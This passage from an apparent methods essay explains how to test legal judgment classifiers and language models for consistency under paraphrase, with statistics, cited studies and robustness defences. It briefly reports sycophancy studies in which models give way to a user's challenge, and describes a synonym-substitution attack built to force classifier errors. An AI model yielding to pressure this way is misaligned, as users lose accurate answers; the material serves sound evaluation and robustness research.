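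Flip rates can also miss a consistent change. In one experiment in *Compared to What?*, the language model Qwen3-32B classified each of 4,472 short biographies as describing a professor or a nurse. Swapping the person's gender flipped the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did. But changing a man to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 on average. Few answers flipped because most biographies were far from the threshold between the two answers.

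### Gaps of equal size at different probabilities

Two of the 2023 researchers later helped write *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024), which criticizes most of the measures in their earlier forecasting experiment for treating a difference of 0.10 the same way at every probability. A change from 0.50 to 0.40 counts the same as one from 0.99 to 0.89, even though the second makes the opposite outcome eleven times as likely, raising its probability from 0.01 to 0.11.

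Their alternative treats the two probabilities as prices in a betting market. If a forecaster offers prices of 0.7 and 0.4 on the same event in different words, a trader can make a profit whatever happens. The trader's guaranteed profit is greatest, at 0.095, when the trades move both prices to 0.555. For two probabilities p and q, the greatest guaranteed profit is

V = −2 ln(√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)))

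The gap is about 0.010 when the prediction changes from 0.50 to 0.40, and 0.057 when it changes from 0.99 to 0.89. The best single probability for predictions of 0.7 and 0.4 is 0.555, their average on the log-odds scale. The same rule gives the best single probability for any number of paraphrases.

Paleka and colleagues count a pair as inconsistent only if V is at least 0.01, because a forecast of 48% on one run and 50% on the next is no reason to reject a model. Someone testing a legal classifier could set a similar tolerance, but should choose it before seeing the gaps.

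Log-odds can exaggerate changes that hardly matter in practice. A rise in probability from 0.999 to 0.9999 is a log-odds gap of 2.3, as large as a rise from 0.50 to 0.91. Log-odds gaps are better for studying how the classifier works, while probability gaps and flips are closer to what a user would notice. A good test report gives all three.

### How uneven the 50% and 7% really are

The flip rates for the most-attended fact are 50% towards "violation" and 7% away from it, which Fluri and colleagues describe as "a strong bias towards positive predictions". The percentages make the difference look larger than it is, because the classifier predicts "violation" about three times as often as "no violation".

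The earlier reconstruction, which assumes a representative sample and one test per case, gives about 62 flips towards "violation" and 26 away from it. The rates differ by a factor of seven, but the counts differ by a factor of only 2.4. If 62 predictions had flipped in each direction, the rates would still have been 50% and about 16%. Still, 36 more predictions moved towards "violation" than away from it, which would raise the share of predicted violations by about 7 percentage points.

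### Four possible explanations

One explanation is that rewording adds a similar amount to the log-odds of every case, perhaps because of the paraphraser's style. An increase of 0.5 would change every prediction with a probability between about 0.38 and 0.50 to "violation" and would not flip any existing "violation" predictions.

The "no violation" predictions may also have started closer to the threshold. If most of them were around 0.45 and most "violation" predictions were around 0.90, random changes of equal size would flip many of the first group and few of the second. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), a study of models that give in to a user's suggestion, makes the same point about its own flip rates. A suggestion flips an answer only if its effect is at least as large as the answer's initial lead, so a model with fewer flips may simply have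 started with larger leads.

Closeness to the threshold cannot easily explain a flip rate of 50% if each case was tested with only one paraphrase. When upward and downward changes are equally likely, a prediction that starts below the threshold will cross it at most half the time, and usually less. But if the researchers counted a case as flipped when any of its three paraphrases changed the prediction, a 21% chance of a flip per paraphrase would be enough to produce the 50% rate, assuming independence.

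Another possibility is that a paraphrase blurs a detail the classifier relies on, which may move the prediction towards what the classifier would give an uninformative case. That prediction could well be above 0.5, because the classifier predicts "violation" three quarters of the time even though its training set was balanced. Low predictions would then rise, while very high ones would fall.

Chance in the original wording can also produce uneven rates. Suppose 90% of the possible wordings of a case lead to "violation". If the original is one of the other 10%, a new wording will flip the prediction 90% of the time. If the original leads to "violation", a new wording will flip it only 10% of the time. The rates are very different, but the expected number of flips in each direction is the same, 9% of cases. This could explain much of the difference between 50% and 7%, but not the difference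 between 62 and 26 flips.

### Comparing gaps within bands

To distinguish these explanations, a tester can group cases by their original log-odds and calculate the mean signed log-odds gap in each group. The table gives the expected gap at four starting points under three of the explanations. The last column shows the gap if a paraphrase moves the log-odds 30% of the way to the value for a default probability of 0.75.

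| Original probability | Constant shift of +0.50 | Closeness to the threshold only | Loss of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | +0.50 | 0 | +0.85 |
| 0.40 | +0.50 | 0 | +0.45 |
| 0.65 | +0.50 | 0 | +0.14 |
| 0.90 | +0.50 | 0 | −0.33 |

A tester can tell a constant shift from a loss of information by looking at the cases near 0.90, where the gap is positive under one explanation and negative under the other. The cases near 0.40 are not enough on their own. If more than one explanation applies, the pattern will be a mixture.

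Chance in the original wording produces much the same pattern as a loss of information, because unusually low original predictions tend to rise after paraphrasing and unusually high ones tend to fall. To tell chance from information loss, the tester can use one paraphrase to group the cases and a different one to calculate the gap from the original. The mean gap in each group should then be close to zero if the original is just one wording among many, but the gaps will remain if paraphrases lose information.

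*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* divides items into five equal groups according to their starting lead. In the legal experiment, only about 125 of the 500 cases started as "no violation", so dividing these into five groups would put about 25 cases in each. Using all 2,998 test cases would give about 150 per group.

The tester should include confident predictions in the analysis. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) ran about 760,000 controlled tests of how eleven language models respond when a user challenges their answer. The effect of a challenge on whether the answer flipped was several times larger near a model's decision boundary. But where the total effect was greatest, about half of it still came from items on which the model was certain. They also found that pressure shifted yes-or-no answers towards "no", so a flip in one direction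 may partly reflect a general preference for one answer.

### The repeat baseline

A gap is evidence of sensitivity to wording only if it is larger than the repeat baseline, which is how often the model gives different predictions when it receives the identical text twice. The classifier in the central experiment does not sample its predictions at random, so its repeat baseline should be zero. A tester can confirm this by running the original cases twice.

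Language models that sample their answers vary even when the input stays the same. In their forecasting experiment, Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo each question four times in identical words, and the highest and lowest probabilities differed by more than 0.2 on 6% of questions. With four different wordings, this happened on about 30%. Randomness therefore accounts for about a fifth of these large gaps, even after the researchers reduced it by taking the median of several answers to each query.

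Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, build this comparison into their measure. They tested 25 judge models on 880 items with two wordings of the instructions and sent each wording twice. Their corrected score is

agreement between the two wordings − agreement between repeats of the same wording

A negative score means rewording reduces agreement more than repetition does. Among the models with high repeat agreement, the average reduction was 18.1 percentage points for rating the coherence of summaries, 5.7 for checking facts, 4.5 for choosing the better of two responses and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant passage.

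The large drop for coherence comes partly from its five-point scale. When the researchers merged the ratings into "high" and "low", the drop shrank to 7.4 points. Similarly, a test that records only whether a legal classifier predicts "violation" or "no violation" will miss changes that appear only in the probabilities.

Suppose a model answers "violation" with probability p under one wording and q under the other. If the tester repeats both wordings, the expected corrected score is

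−(p − q)²

For a model that always gives the same answer to the same text, p and q are each 0 or 1, so the size of the score is the flip rate. The score can be surprisingly small when a model samples its answers. If rewording raises the probability of "violation" from 0.5 to 0.7, the size of the score is only 0.04.

Repeating only the original wording would give a misleading result. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.9, the two wordings agree 58% of the time, while repeats of the original agree only 52% of the time, so rewording would seem to improve agreement. Repeats of the new wording agree 82% of the time. Repeats of the two wordings therefore average 67% agreement, and rewording lowers agreement by 9 percentage points, which matches the formula.

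Subtracting the repeat baseline works poorly for very noisy models. One version of DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same coherence rating 62.8% of the time under different wordings and 63.0% of the time under identical wording. The corrected score of −0.002 looks like near-perfect stability, but the ratings already varied so much under identical wording that rewording could do little to reduce agreement further. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore do not interpret scores when repeat agreement is below 0.90. This rule can shift the average score, because repeat agreement is also part of the score. Including the noisy models reduces the average loss of agreement on coherence from 18.1 to 15.8 points.

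The software around a model can have a similar effect. When the researchers ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent harness, a program that sent it items in batches of fifty, its repeat agreement on coherence fell from 99.8% to 68.4%. Agreement between wordings fell less, from 79.2% to 56.0%. The apparent effect of rewording therefore shrank from 20.6 to 12.4 points, even though the model had become less reliable. A legal tool needs testing in the setting where people will use it.

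*JudgeSense* reworded the instructions and left the text under judgment unchanged, and nobody independently checked that the wordings were equivalent. Its figures therefore do not measure how much rewording a case fact would change a prediction, but a legal tester can use the same method. If the tester can read a language model's probability of "violation" for each version, comparing those probabilities avoids sampling noise. Otherwise, the tester has to estimate them by sampling each version many times. With 20 samples per version, each estimated probability near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.11, so a single gap of 0.11 could easily be noise.

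### Controls for the size of the edit

Many studies of paired prompts use paraphrase as the control rather than the treatment. *Compared to What?* swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions in which gender should not have mattered. A DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters changed its answer on 14.9% of the questions after the gender swap and on 14.1% after a sentence was paraphrased to change a similar share of the text. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), though without the paraphrase control, the 14.9% could have looked like gender bias. A 70-billion-parameter model changed its answer less often, on 7.4% of questions after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase, and this small difference was significant (p = 0.038).

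Matching the edits in size matters because larger edits cause more flips. In a separate experiment on medical advice, the researchers raised the share of changed text from 5% to 60%. The flip rate rose from 6% to 14% on whether a patient could manage at home, and from 5% to 13% on whether the patient needed a clinic visit. It stayed flat on a third question because the model almost always answered "yes". Comparing a light edit with a heavy paraphrase could therefore hide a real effect of the light edit.

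In the legal test, paraphrase is the treatment, so the right control depends on what the tester wants to learn.

| Aim | Suitable control |
|---|---|
| Find out whether wording matters at all | The identical text again |
| Find out whether one fact is unusually sensitive | A paraphrase of another fact in the same case, with a similar share of words changed |
| Separate rewording from any change to the text | A change that leaves the words alone, such as removing the paragraph number |
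| Compare sensitivity to wording and to meaning | An edit of similar size that changes the meaning |

The classifier in the central experiment gives identical text the same prediction every time, so any gap after a valid paraphrase comes from the rewording. The other controls provide a comparison for the size of that gap. For example, a tester could reverse who struck whom in a fact and compare the resulting gap with the gap from a paraphrase that changes as many words. If the paraphrase moves the log-odds just as far, the classifier is no more sensitive to who struck whom than to the choice of words.

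Running the test on an edit with an obvious effect also shows whether the test can detect one. The researchers swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model's answer flipped 87% of the time, 84 percentage points more than after a matched paraphrase. As expected, raising the patient's age by one year did not significantly raise the flip rate.

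A repeat baseline cannot replace a control for edit size. The researchers tested 24 combinations of edit, medical question and model. In 14 of them, the edit changed the answers more than repeated sampling did, but in 12 of those 14, the edit had no significant effect beyond that of a matched paraphrase. Part of this difference may arise because the two comparisons used different statistics.

### How much information 15,000 tests contain

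Fluri and colleagues describe the 30 random-fact tests on each case as "independent", but all 30 start from the same prediction, so their results are correlated.

Education researchers face a similar problem when they study students who share a class. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives a standard correction, the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of tests per case and ρ is the correlation between results from the same case. With 30 tests per case and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 0.2 × 29 = 6.8. The 15,000 tests then contain about as much information as 2,200 independent tests (15,000/6.8). A confidence interval that ignores the correlation would be too narrow by a factor of about 2.6.

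The 0.2 is an illustration, since the paper does not report the correlation. With a correlation of 0.5, the tests would be equivalent to about 970 independent ones. If all the tests on each case gave the same result, the full set would be equivalent to only 500, one for each case.

It is therefore better to test more cases than to add paraphrases to the same ones. Five tests on each of the 2,998 cases in the full test set would total about 15,000, the same as 30 tests on each of 500 cases. With a correlation of 0.2, the tests on the full set would be worth about 8,300 independent tests, nearly four times as many as the tests on 500 cases.

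Resampling whole cases in the bootstrap, as in the comparison of two facts, accounts for this correlation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) takes the same approach with paraphrased questions. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, Miller found in 2024 that standard errors that account for such grouping can be more than three times as large as the usual ones.

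Cases may also resemble one another, for example when they concern the same law in the same country. Bellibatlu and colleagues found a similar problem with their 25 judge models, which came from only eight developers. When they treated models from the same developer as related, the standard errors grew by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.6. Only two of the four tasks still showed a loss clearly above two percentage points, the smallest loss they considered meaningful. If a legal dataset contains groups of closely related cases, the tester can resample those groups instead.

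A claim that a classifier is consistent also needs an upper limit on the flip rate. If none of 500 independent cases flips, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6% (95% upper limit). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* sets in advance the largest difference that would count as negligible. A tester who does the same can call the classifier consistent only if the whole confidence interval lies within that limit.

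### Testing the direction of the flips

McNemar's test is a standard way to check whether predictions flip in one direction more often than in the other, beyond what chance would explain. It uses one pair of predictions per case and excludes pairs that agree. If rewording does not change the overall share of predicted violations, each flip is equally likely to go in either direction.

In the reconstruction, 62 of the 88 flips go towards "violation". If flips were equally likely in either direction, the expected number would be 44, with a standard deviation of about 4.7, so 62 is 3.8 standard deviations above it. The probability of a split at least this uneven would be below 1 in 1,000. If the 7% was a share of all 500 cases, the split would be 62 to 35, and the probability would be about 0.6%.

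The evidence would be weaker if Fluri and colleagues counted a case whenever any of its three paraphrases flipped the prediction, and usually only one did. A single paraphrase per case would then produce about 21 flips towards "violation" and 9 away from it. With so few flips, the p-value depends noticeably on the version of the McNemar test. The exact version gives 0.043, while the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result, gives 0.029. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, prefer the mid-p version because the exact one is too cautious.

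A significant result would show that rewording changed the share of predicted violations, but not why. The share may have changed because more cases started just below the threshold than just above it, for example, so the comparison within bands is still necessary.

McNemar's test is also misleading when the tester uses several paraphrases and counts a case as flipped if any of them changes the prediction. In the earlier example, where 90% of all wordings lead to "violation", a single paraphrase flips 9% of cases in each direction. With three paraphrases, about 10% of cases have at least one flip towards "violation" and 24% have at least one flip away from it, even though rewording doesn't shift predictions either way on average. The tester should therefore pick one paraphrase per case at random before seeing the predictions. To use all the paraphrases, the tester can average the signed changes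 in outcome within each case and bootstrap whole cases.

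## What a changed prediction proves about the classifier

When rewording one fact flips a prediction, Fluri and colleagues conclude that the classifier is wrong about at least one of the two versions, even if nobody can tell which one. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The two texts describe the same case.
2. The same case has one correct outcome.
3. The classifier predicted two different outcomes.
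4. Therefore, at least one of its predictions is wrong.

The argument is valid, so anyone who doubts the conclusion has to doubt a premise. How much the conclusion matters also depends on whether the classifier is meant to judge cases or to predict what the Court decided.

### When the two texts describe different cases

If a paraphrase changes the meaning of a fact, the two predictions can differ and both be right. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) reports the 560,000 tests described earlier. About 62% of the failures that people checked were genuine, and faulty changes to the input were the most common cause of false alarms. For example, one program meant to add a harmless misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile.

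A yes-or-no classifier can't give two different answers that are both acceptable, which rules out one source of false alarms. In the one task where the models had to choose among three fixed answers, comparing the outputs caused no false alarms. Nearly all false alarms for a legal classifier should therefore come from invalid paraphrases.

Rerunning a failed test does not show whether the paraphrase was valid. Cho and colleagues reran all 99,099 failed tests nine times, and 28% failed all ten runs. Among the failures that people had checked, 21% of the genuine ones failed every time, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by a faulty input. The higher rate for these false alarms makes sense, because a model that responds correctly to a change of meaning should do so on every run. The classifier in the central experiment always gives the same text the same prediction, so all its flips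 would repeat whether or not the paraphrase was valid.

One flip on a valid paraphrase is enough to prove the classifier inconsistent, even if a few other paraphrases are invalid. Invalid paraphrases matter more for the flip rate, which they can inflate. If 38% of the roughly 88 reconstructed flips were false alarms, as in Cho and colleagues' sample, about 55 would be genuine. The manual check should have kept the share of false alarms below 38%, but nobody has measured it.

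### Deciding a case and predicting a decision

Legal philosophers disagree about whether every case has one correct outcome. One school holds that legal rules often leave more than one answer open (Steging and Zbiegień, 2025, *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*). Ronald Dworkin replied that even a hard case has a right answer, which proper interpretation can find.

The Court's practice gives some reason for doubt. A Chamber of seven judges hears most cases, but some go on to a Grand Chamber of 17, which can reach a different result. According to *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (2024), the judges often disagree in the "key cases" that the Court selects each year, many of which raise new legal issues.

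If the law leaves both outcomes open, neither prediction need be wrong as a decision. But for a tool meant to judge cases, changing the prediction on a valid paraphrase, such as "jobless" for "unemployed", is still a defect, because neither side of the philosophical debate treats a choice of synonym as a legal reason.

A tool that predicts the Court's decisions is correct when its prediction matches what the Court held, so if it makes opposite predictions for two wordings of the same case, one must be wrong. But a wrong prediction does not prove that the tool is defective. When a good forecaster gives many events an 80% chance, about one in five will not happen. A forecaster is at fault only for using the evidence badly, and the wording of a text can itself be evidence.

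Even "what the Court held" can be ambiguous. Steging and Zbiegień trained classifiers on the facts of fair-trial cases and tested them on 34 later Grand Chamber judgments. Classifiers trained on Chamber judgments did no better than chance, while those trained only on Grand Chamber judgments did somewhat better on average. This is weak evidence of a real difference, because the test set was tiny and the results varied widely between training runs. The study does show that a developer has to choose which decision the classifier should predict.

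### Wording as evidence of the outcome

Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022) write in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* that court staff draft the facts section of a judgment during the proceedings but finalise it only after the judges have decided. The Court may stress the national authorities' failures when it finds a violation and their efforts to comply when it finds none. Two descriptions of the same events could therefore differ in how strongly they suggest the result.

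Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, compared predictions from two descriptions of the same cases: the facts section of the final judgment or decision, and the summary that the Court sends to the government concerned, often years earlier. For cases decided in 2019, a model that encodes each fact separately had a macro-F1 score of 0.92 with the final facts and 0.64 with the summaries. For 2016 to 2018, its scores were 0.82 to 0.84 with the final facts and 0.66 or 0.67 with the summaries. For 2020, it scored higher with the summaries (0.60) than with the final facts (0.56), and the researchers could not explain why.

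Besides hindsight, missing information could explain the gap, because the early summaries give only the applicant's side. But the model read only the first eight facts of each final text, which usually cover the applicant and the procedure. A score of 0.92 from such material suggests that something other than the substance of the complaint revealed the outcome.

Santosh and colleagues found a likely source in the 2019 dataset that Fluri and colleagues used. Nearly all the inadmissible complaints that it labels "no violation" open with a standard sentence giving the applicant's name, nationality and legal representative. In admissible cases, this information appears in a separate section, which the dataset leaves out. That section comes before the facts, so the facts in admissible cases also start at a higher paragraph number.

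Classifiers learned to use both the word "represented" and paragraph numbers as cues. Inserting "represented" into the facts of a case with a violation flipped the predictions of trained models. When Santosh and colleagues removed the paragraph numbers from the test cases, the macro-F1 score of a model trained with the numbers fell from 81 to 51.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a dataset has equal numbers of "violation" and "no violation" cases, and that the word "represented" appears in 7% of the "violation" cases and 70% of the "no violation" cases. Then 9% of the cases with the word have a violation, compared with 76% of those without it. A classifier that used only this word would give accurate probabilities on the Court's own texts. But if a paraphrase changed "was represented by a lawyer" to "had a lawyer acting for him", the predicted probability of a violation would rise from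 0.09 to 0.76. That would be a mistake even for a classifier meant only to predict outcomes, because the complaint would still be inadmissible.

This could explain part of the difference between the 50% and 7% flip rates in the attention-selected design. If the most-attended fact in many "no violation" cases was the opening sentence of an inadmissible complaint, rewording it could have removed the cue and moved the prediction towards "violation". The random-fact design never reworded the first fact, so it would have missed this effect. Fluri and colleagues do not report which facts received the most attention, so this is a guess. A tester could check it by repeating the experiment on admissible cases only.

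Similar cues appear in other courts' texts. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues studied 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026). They trained a classifier on 5,000 three-word phrases and had a language model pick out 200 that might reveal the result, such as "claimant failed to". A classifier that used only those 200 phrases had a macro-F1 score of 56, compared with 62 for the full classifier and about 51 for legal experts who read the same material.

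The list of 200 phrases is rough, since a law professor agreed with the language model on only 53% of a sample of 30. One phrase, "unauthorised deduction from", may only identify a claim about unpaid wages. The classifier also depended on the list less than the score of 56 suggests, since masking those phrases in the test cases lowered its score by only 1.4 points. Still, the input was summaries written by a language model that had been told to leave out the outcome, so rewriting a text with a language model does not reliably remove cues to the outcome.

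### Why a wording cue may still be a defect

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge is Power*, argue that legal classifiers should use only the information that should determine a judgment, and not other features of the text, such as grammar and the writer's habits. Under the rule of law, they argue, changing the grammar or style must not change the judgment. But they found that a small substitution of characters reversed a LEGAL-BERT prediction, and that the tokens with the most influence on predictions were mostly punctuation marks and function words.

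Ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal that a classifier relies on a court's writing habits, because the training and test cases come from the same court and share those habits. A classifier that has learned them does well on both sets, but its accuracy may fall when someone else writes the text.

This argument assumes that style is unrelated to the outcome. If the Court's staff write differently once they know the result, style can help a classifier predict that result. That is little help to a lawyer with a pending case, however, because nobody has written the final facts section yet. In *Legal Judgment Prediction*, Medvedeva and McBride (2023) describe a similar problem across the field. Of 171 papers that set out to predict court decisions, they found only 12 with data suitable for predicting future decisions.

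Classifiers can also perform about as well when trained without the cues that researchers have found so far. When Santosh and colleagues trained a model on texts without paragraph numbers, its macro-F1 score was 82.7, compared with 81.2 for the model trained with them. Watson and colleagues' classifier scored 61.6 after they removed the 200 phrases from its training data, compared with 62.3 before. Text written before a decision also helps somewhat in predicting it. In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026), forecasts based on court filings from before the outcome were right for about three in five documents, compared with 45% for always guessing the most common of the three outcomes.

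Scholars who only sort finished judgments by outcome can accept a classifier that relies on the Court's phrasing, as long as they do not treat it as a model of legal reasoning. But for a lawyer assessing a client's case, a prediction that changes when a fact is reworded is a defect.

### Different probabilities but the same outcome

If the probability falls from 0.91 to 0.80, the classifier still predicts a violation, so the argument that one outcome must be wrong does not apply. A similar argument works for the probabilities. Let p and q be the two predictions, and suppose both texts carry the same evidence, so that there is one best probability r for the case. Then

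|p − r| + |q − r| ≥ |p − q|

At least one prediction must therefore be off by at least half the gap between them. If the predicted probabilities are 0.91 and 0.80, at least one is off by 0.055 or more, whatever the value of r. If they are 0.51 and 0.49, the predicted outcome flips, but both could be within 0.01 of the best probability.

An error that leaves the predicted outcome unchanged can still matter, depending on how people use the predicted probability. A law firm that only takes cases with at least an 85% chance of success would accept a client at 0.91 but turn the same client away at 0.80.

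The Court's decision in one case cannot show which of these two probabilities was the better estimate. If the Court found a violation, 0.91 was closer to the result, but 0.80 may still have been the better one. A tester can find out only by comparing how well the original and reworded predictions match the outcomes across many cases.

Language models that sample their answers can also change their predictions by chance. In Cho and colleagues' study, 17% of the paraphrase tests failed, but so did 10% of the tests that left the text unchanged. Whatever the cause, when two predictions for the same facts differ, at least one is wrong.

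### Errors corrected and errors created

When rewording a fact changes the prediction, the consistency argument shows only that one of the two predictions is wrong. The case's label in the Court's dataset shows which one. Because the label matches exactly one of them, each change either corrects an error or creates one. Fluri and colleagues do not report how many changes fall into each group, though counting them would require only the existing predictions and labels.

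Based on the classifier's accuracy figures, about 18% of its "no violation" predictions and 19% of its "violation" predictions were wrong before any fact was reworded. If right and wrong predictions were equally likely to flip, the reconstructed flips in 500 cases would divide roughly as follows.

| Original prediction | Flips | Errors corrected | Errors created |
|---|---|---|---|
| No violation | 62 | 11 | 51 |
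| Violation | 26 | 5 | 21 |
| Total | 88 | 16 | 72 |

Rewording one fact would then create 56 more errors than it corrected, and accuracy would fall from about 82% to 70%. The real fall was probably smaller, because predictions near the threshold flip most easily and are also the most likely to be wrong. If the probabilities are accurate, predictions close to 0.5 are right only about half the time, so flipping them should correct about as many errors as it creates.

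Counting the errors that rewording created and corrected would therefore help to explain the flips. If the two counts were about equal, the classifier probably had low confidence in those cases, and the rewording was enough to change its predictions. If rewording created many more errors than it corrected, it probably removed something the classifier relied on or made the text too unlike the training data.

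The tester should count admissible and inadmissible cases separately. When a prediction for an inadmissible complaint flips to "violation", scoring it against the label adds a new error, although the Court never decided whether there had been a violation.

### Why a stable prediction proves little

A classifier that always predicts "violation" passes every paraphrase test without using any of the facts. A classifier that relied only on paragraph numbers would also pass if the paraphrases kept those numbers, as all three versions do in Fluri and colleagues' worked example.

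Real models can also be consistently wrong, and a paraphrase test cannot detect a wrong answer that stays the same after rewording. Cho and colleagues had correct answers for their original texts, so they could check how often models passed with a wrong answer. The original answer was wrong in about 29% of the paraphrase tests that the models passed.

A tester therefore also needs edits that change the meaning of a case in a known direction. Fluri and colleagues made such edits to bail cases, using records that the news organisation ProPublica had collected to study COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. For each of 1,560 suspects, they gave GPT-3.5-turbo the person's sex, age, current charge and criminal record, and asked whether the suspect should be released on bail.

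They then made ten altered versions of each suspect, five with a less serious record and five with a more serious one. Each version changed one or two details, such as the number of earlier crimes or whether the charge was a felony or a misdemeanour. The answer should never become more lenient when the record is more serious, or harsher when it is less serious.

With the model's temperature (its randomness setting) at zero, 78 suspects (5%) had at least one inconsistent answer. Only ten of these were reversals between yes and no, seven from yes to no and three from no to yes. The others involved an answer that was undecided or left the matter to the judge. Such answers also broke the prompt's instruction to answer only yes or no, but they are weaker evidence of a paradoxical judgment than reversals are. At a temperature of 0.5, there were 21 suspects with inconsistent answers and two reversals.

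Earlier studies asked for a prediction of whether the person would commit another crime within two years. Fluri and colleagues asked for a bail decision instead, because it is clearly unfair to release someone with a worse record when the same person with a better record would be held, whereas an additional crime might conceivably lower the real chance of reoffending. They also tried the original question and found similar inconsistencies, but those count as errors only if a worse record always means a higher risk.

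A model that refuses bail to everyone passes the bail test because its predictions never move in the wrong direction. To catch such a model, the tester also has to require some answers or probabilities to change.

In *Ivanova and Cherkezov*, for example, a tester could add that a Bulgarian court had weighed the demolition against the applicants' age, health and income and found it proportionate. The Court found a violation of Article 8 because the applicants had no such review, so the probability of a violation should fall. The tester would have to edit the other paragraphs on the Bulgarian proceedings to match, and a lawyer would have to confirm that the probability should fall. If it stays the same after this edit, the fact that it also stays the same under paraphrase is no evidence that the classifier takes account of what decided the case.

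## Results for other legal classifiers and for large language models

Researchers have tested other legal models with edits ranging from hiding a single bracket to rewriting a whole scenario. The share of answers that changed ranged from less than 1% to about half, largely because the researchers edited different things. None of them reworded a single case fact without changing its meaning or any other fact, so their results are only partly relevant to Fluri and colleagues' test.

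| What changes | Example | What a changed answer can show |
|---|---|---|
| One word or punctuation mark | A hidden bracket | Reliance on a detail with little or no legal meaning |
| Several words of the text | "failed" becomes "faulted" | Sensitivity to wording, if the meaning survives |
| The question | "yes or no" becomes "no or yes" | Sensitivity to the question, not to the facts |
| The whole scenario | A full machine paraphrase | Sensitivity to wording somewhere in the text |
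| Nothing | The same text sent 20 times | The model's own randomness |
| A detail about a person | A male defendant becomes female | An effect of the detail, or of editing the text at all |

### Hiding one word or punctuation mark

In *Knowledge is Power*, Chen and colleagues tested models that predict which articles of the Convention the Court found violated. They made eight kinds of small edit to the facts of the Court's cases. Most of the edits replaced one word or punctuation mark with a mask, a placeholder that hides it from the model. Legal experts had advised that such edits would never or only rarely change a judgment. In the reversed LEGAL-BERT prediction mentioned earlier, masking an opening square bracket changed the result from no violation to violations of five articles.

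The edits rarely reversed LEGAL-BERT's predictions on this task. The paper states that they changed at least 14.4% of predictions, but its results table gives between 0.17% and 0.34%, depending on the edit. The 2024 conference version by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, *Rethinking the Development of Large Language Models from the Causal Perspective*, drops the 14.4% figure and keeps the low rates in the table, so the low rates are the ones to use.

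The conference version reports that LEGAL-BERT changed up to 11.27% of its predictions on a different task, sorting contract clauses by topic. Chen and colleagues point out that masking a word like "vegetables" in a clause about agriculture can leave even a person unable to name the topic, so many of those changes may be reasonable responses to missing information.

LEGAL-BERT's predictions on the Court's cases rarely changed, but Longformer, a model designed for long documents, changed 18% of its predictions on the same cases when one word was masked.

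This result is also weak evidence about paraphrase, which changes many words at once. If a paraphrase made 30 changes, each with an independent 0.34% chance of altering the prediction, about 10% of predictions would change. The real figure could be higher or lower, because the effects of several changes can add up or cancel out.

### Causality-aware attention as a defence

To make the classifier rely less on irrelevant words, Chen and colleagues altered the attention inside LEGAL-BERT's encoder. A program first extracts statements of who did what, such as "the first applicant had received the supplement", and merges different mentions of the same person. It then marks each pair of words with a number A, which is 1 if the pair seems relevant to the judgment and 0 if not. The encoder already gives each pair an attention score S. The new score is

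S′ = αS + (1 − α)SA

where α is a setting between 0 and 1. A relevant pair keeps its score, because S′ equals S when A is 1. An irrelevant pair has its score multiplied by α.

The formula weakens strong links between irrelevant words but does not remove them. With α at 0.2, a score of 3 falls to 0.6, which lowers the pair's weight from about 20 to 1.8 before the softmax function divides by the total. A score of −3 rises to −0.6, which raises the weight from 0.05 to 0.55, so the method can strengthen a link to which the encoder had given almost no weight. The extraction program may also discard words like "allegedly", which matter in law but add little information about who did what.

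On the Court's cases, the change raised the macro-F1 score from 66.0 to 68.5. Masking a single word then altered 0.25% of predictions, down from 0.34% before the change. This gain was small because the share was already low.

The earlier paper also tested a data-based defence that mixes the original text with a condensed version made from the extracted statements. This raised the macro-F1 score to 67.4, but the resulting model changed its predictions slightly more often than ordinary LEGAL-BERT under all eight edits, so a more accurate classifier is not necessarily more consistent.

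Both defences change how the encoder processes words, so Fluri and colleagues would have had to retrain theirs to use either one.

### Synonyms chosen to cause errors

Raj and Devi (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Legal Judgement Systems*, used a much harsher test on the same 2019 dataset, with the same yes-or-no labels as Fluri and colleagues. Their attack deletes each word in turn to find which words most affect the prediction. It then replaces those words with near-synonyms to try to make the prediction wrong.

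They also tried two defences. One adds back-translated texts to the training data, meaning texts that a program has translated into French and back into English. The other is adversarial training, which adds attacked texts with their original labels. After three rounds of ordinary training, the model goes through seven rounds in which the attack generates new examples and the model trains on both kinds of text. Training minimises

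loss on original texts + γ × loss on attacked texts

where γ sets how much the attacked texts count. The table gives the accuracy of two models in percent. LEGAL-BERT received only the last 512 word pieces of each case, while H-BERT processed the whole case in overlapping chunks.

| Model and training | Original texts | Attacked texts |
|---|---|---|
| LEGAL-BERT, ordinary | 83.4 | 36.3 |
| LEGAL-BERT, with back-translation | Not reported | 39.4 |
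| LEGAL-BERT, adversarial | 82.0 | 64.1 |
| H-BERT, ordinary | 81.0 | 39.2 |
| H-BERT, with back-translation | Not reported | 46.1 |
| H-BERT, adversarial | 83.7 | 69.3 |

If the attacked cases resembled the test set, the attack changed at least 47% of LEGAL-BERT's predictions. This is far more than the roughly 18% reconstructed for the most-attended fact, but the attack could change words anywhere in the model's input and selected them to cause errors.

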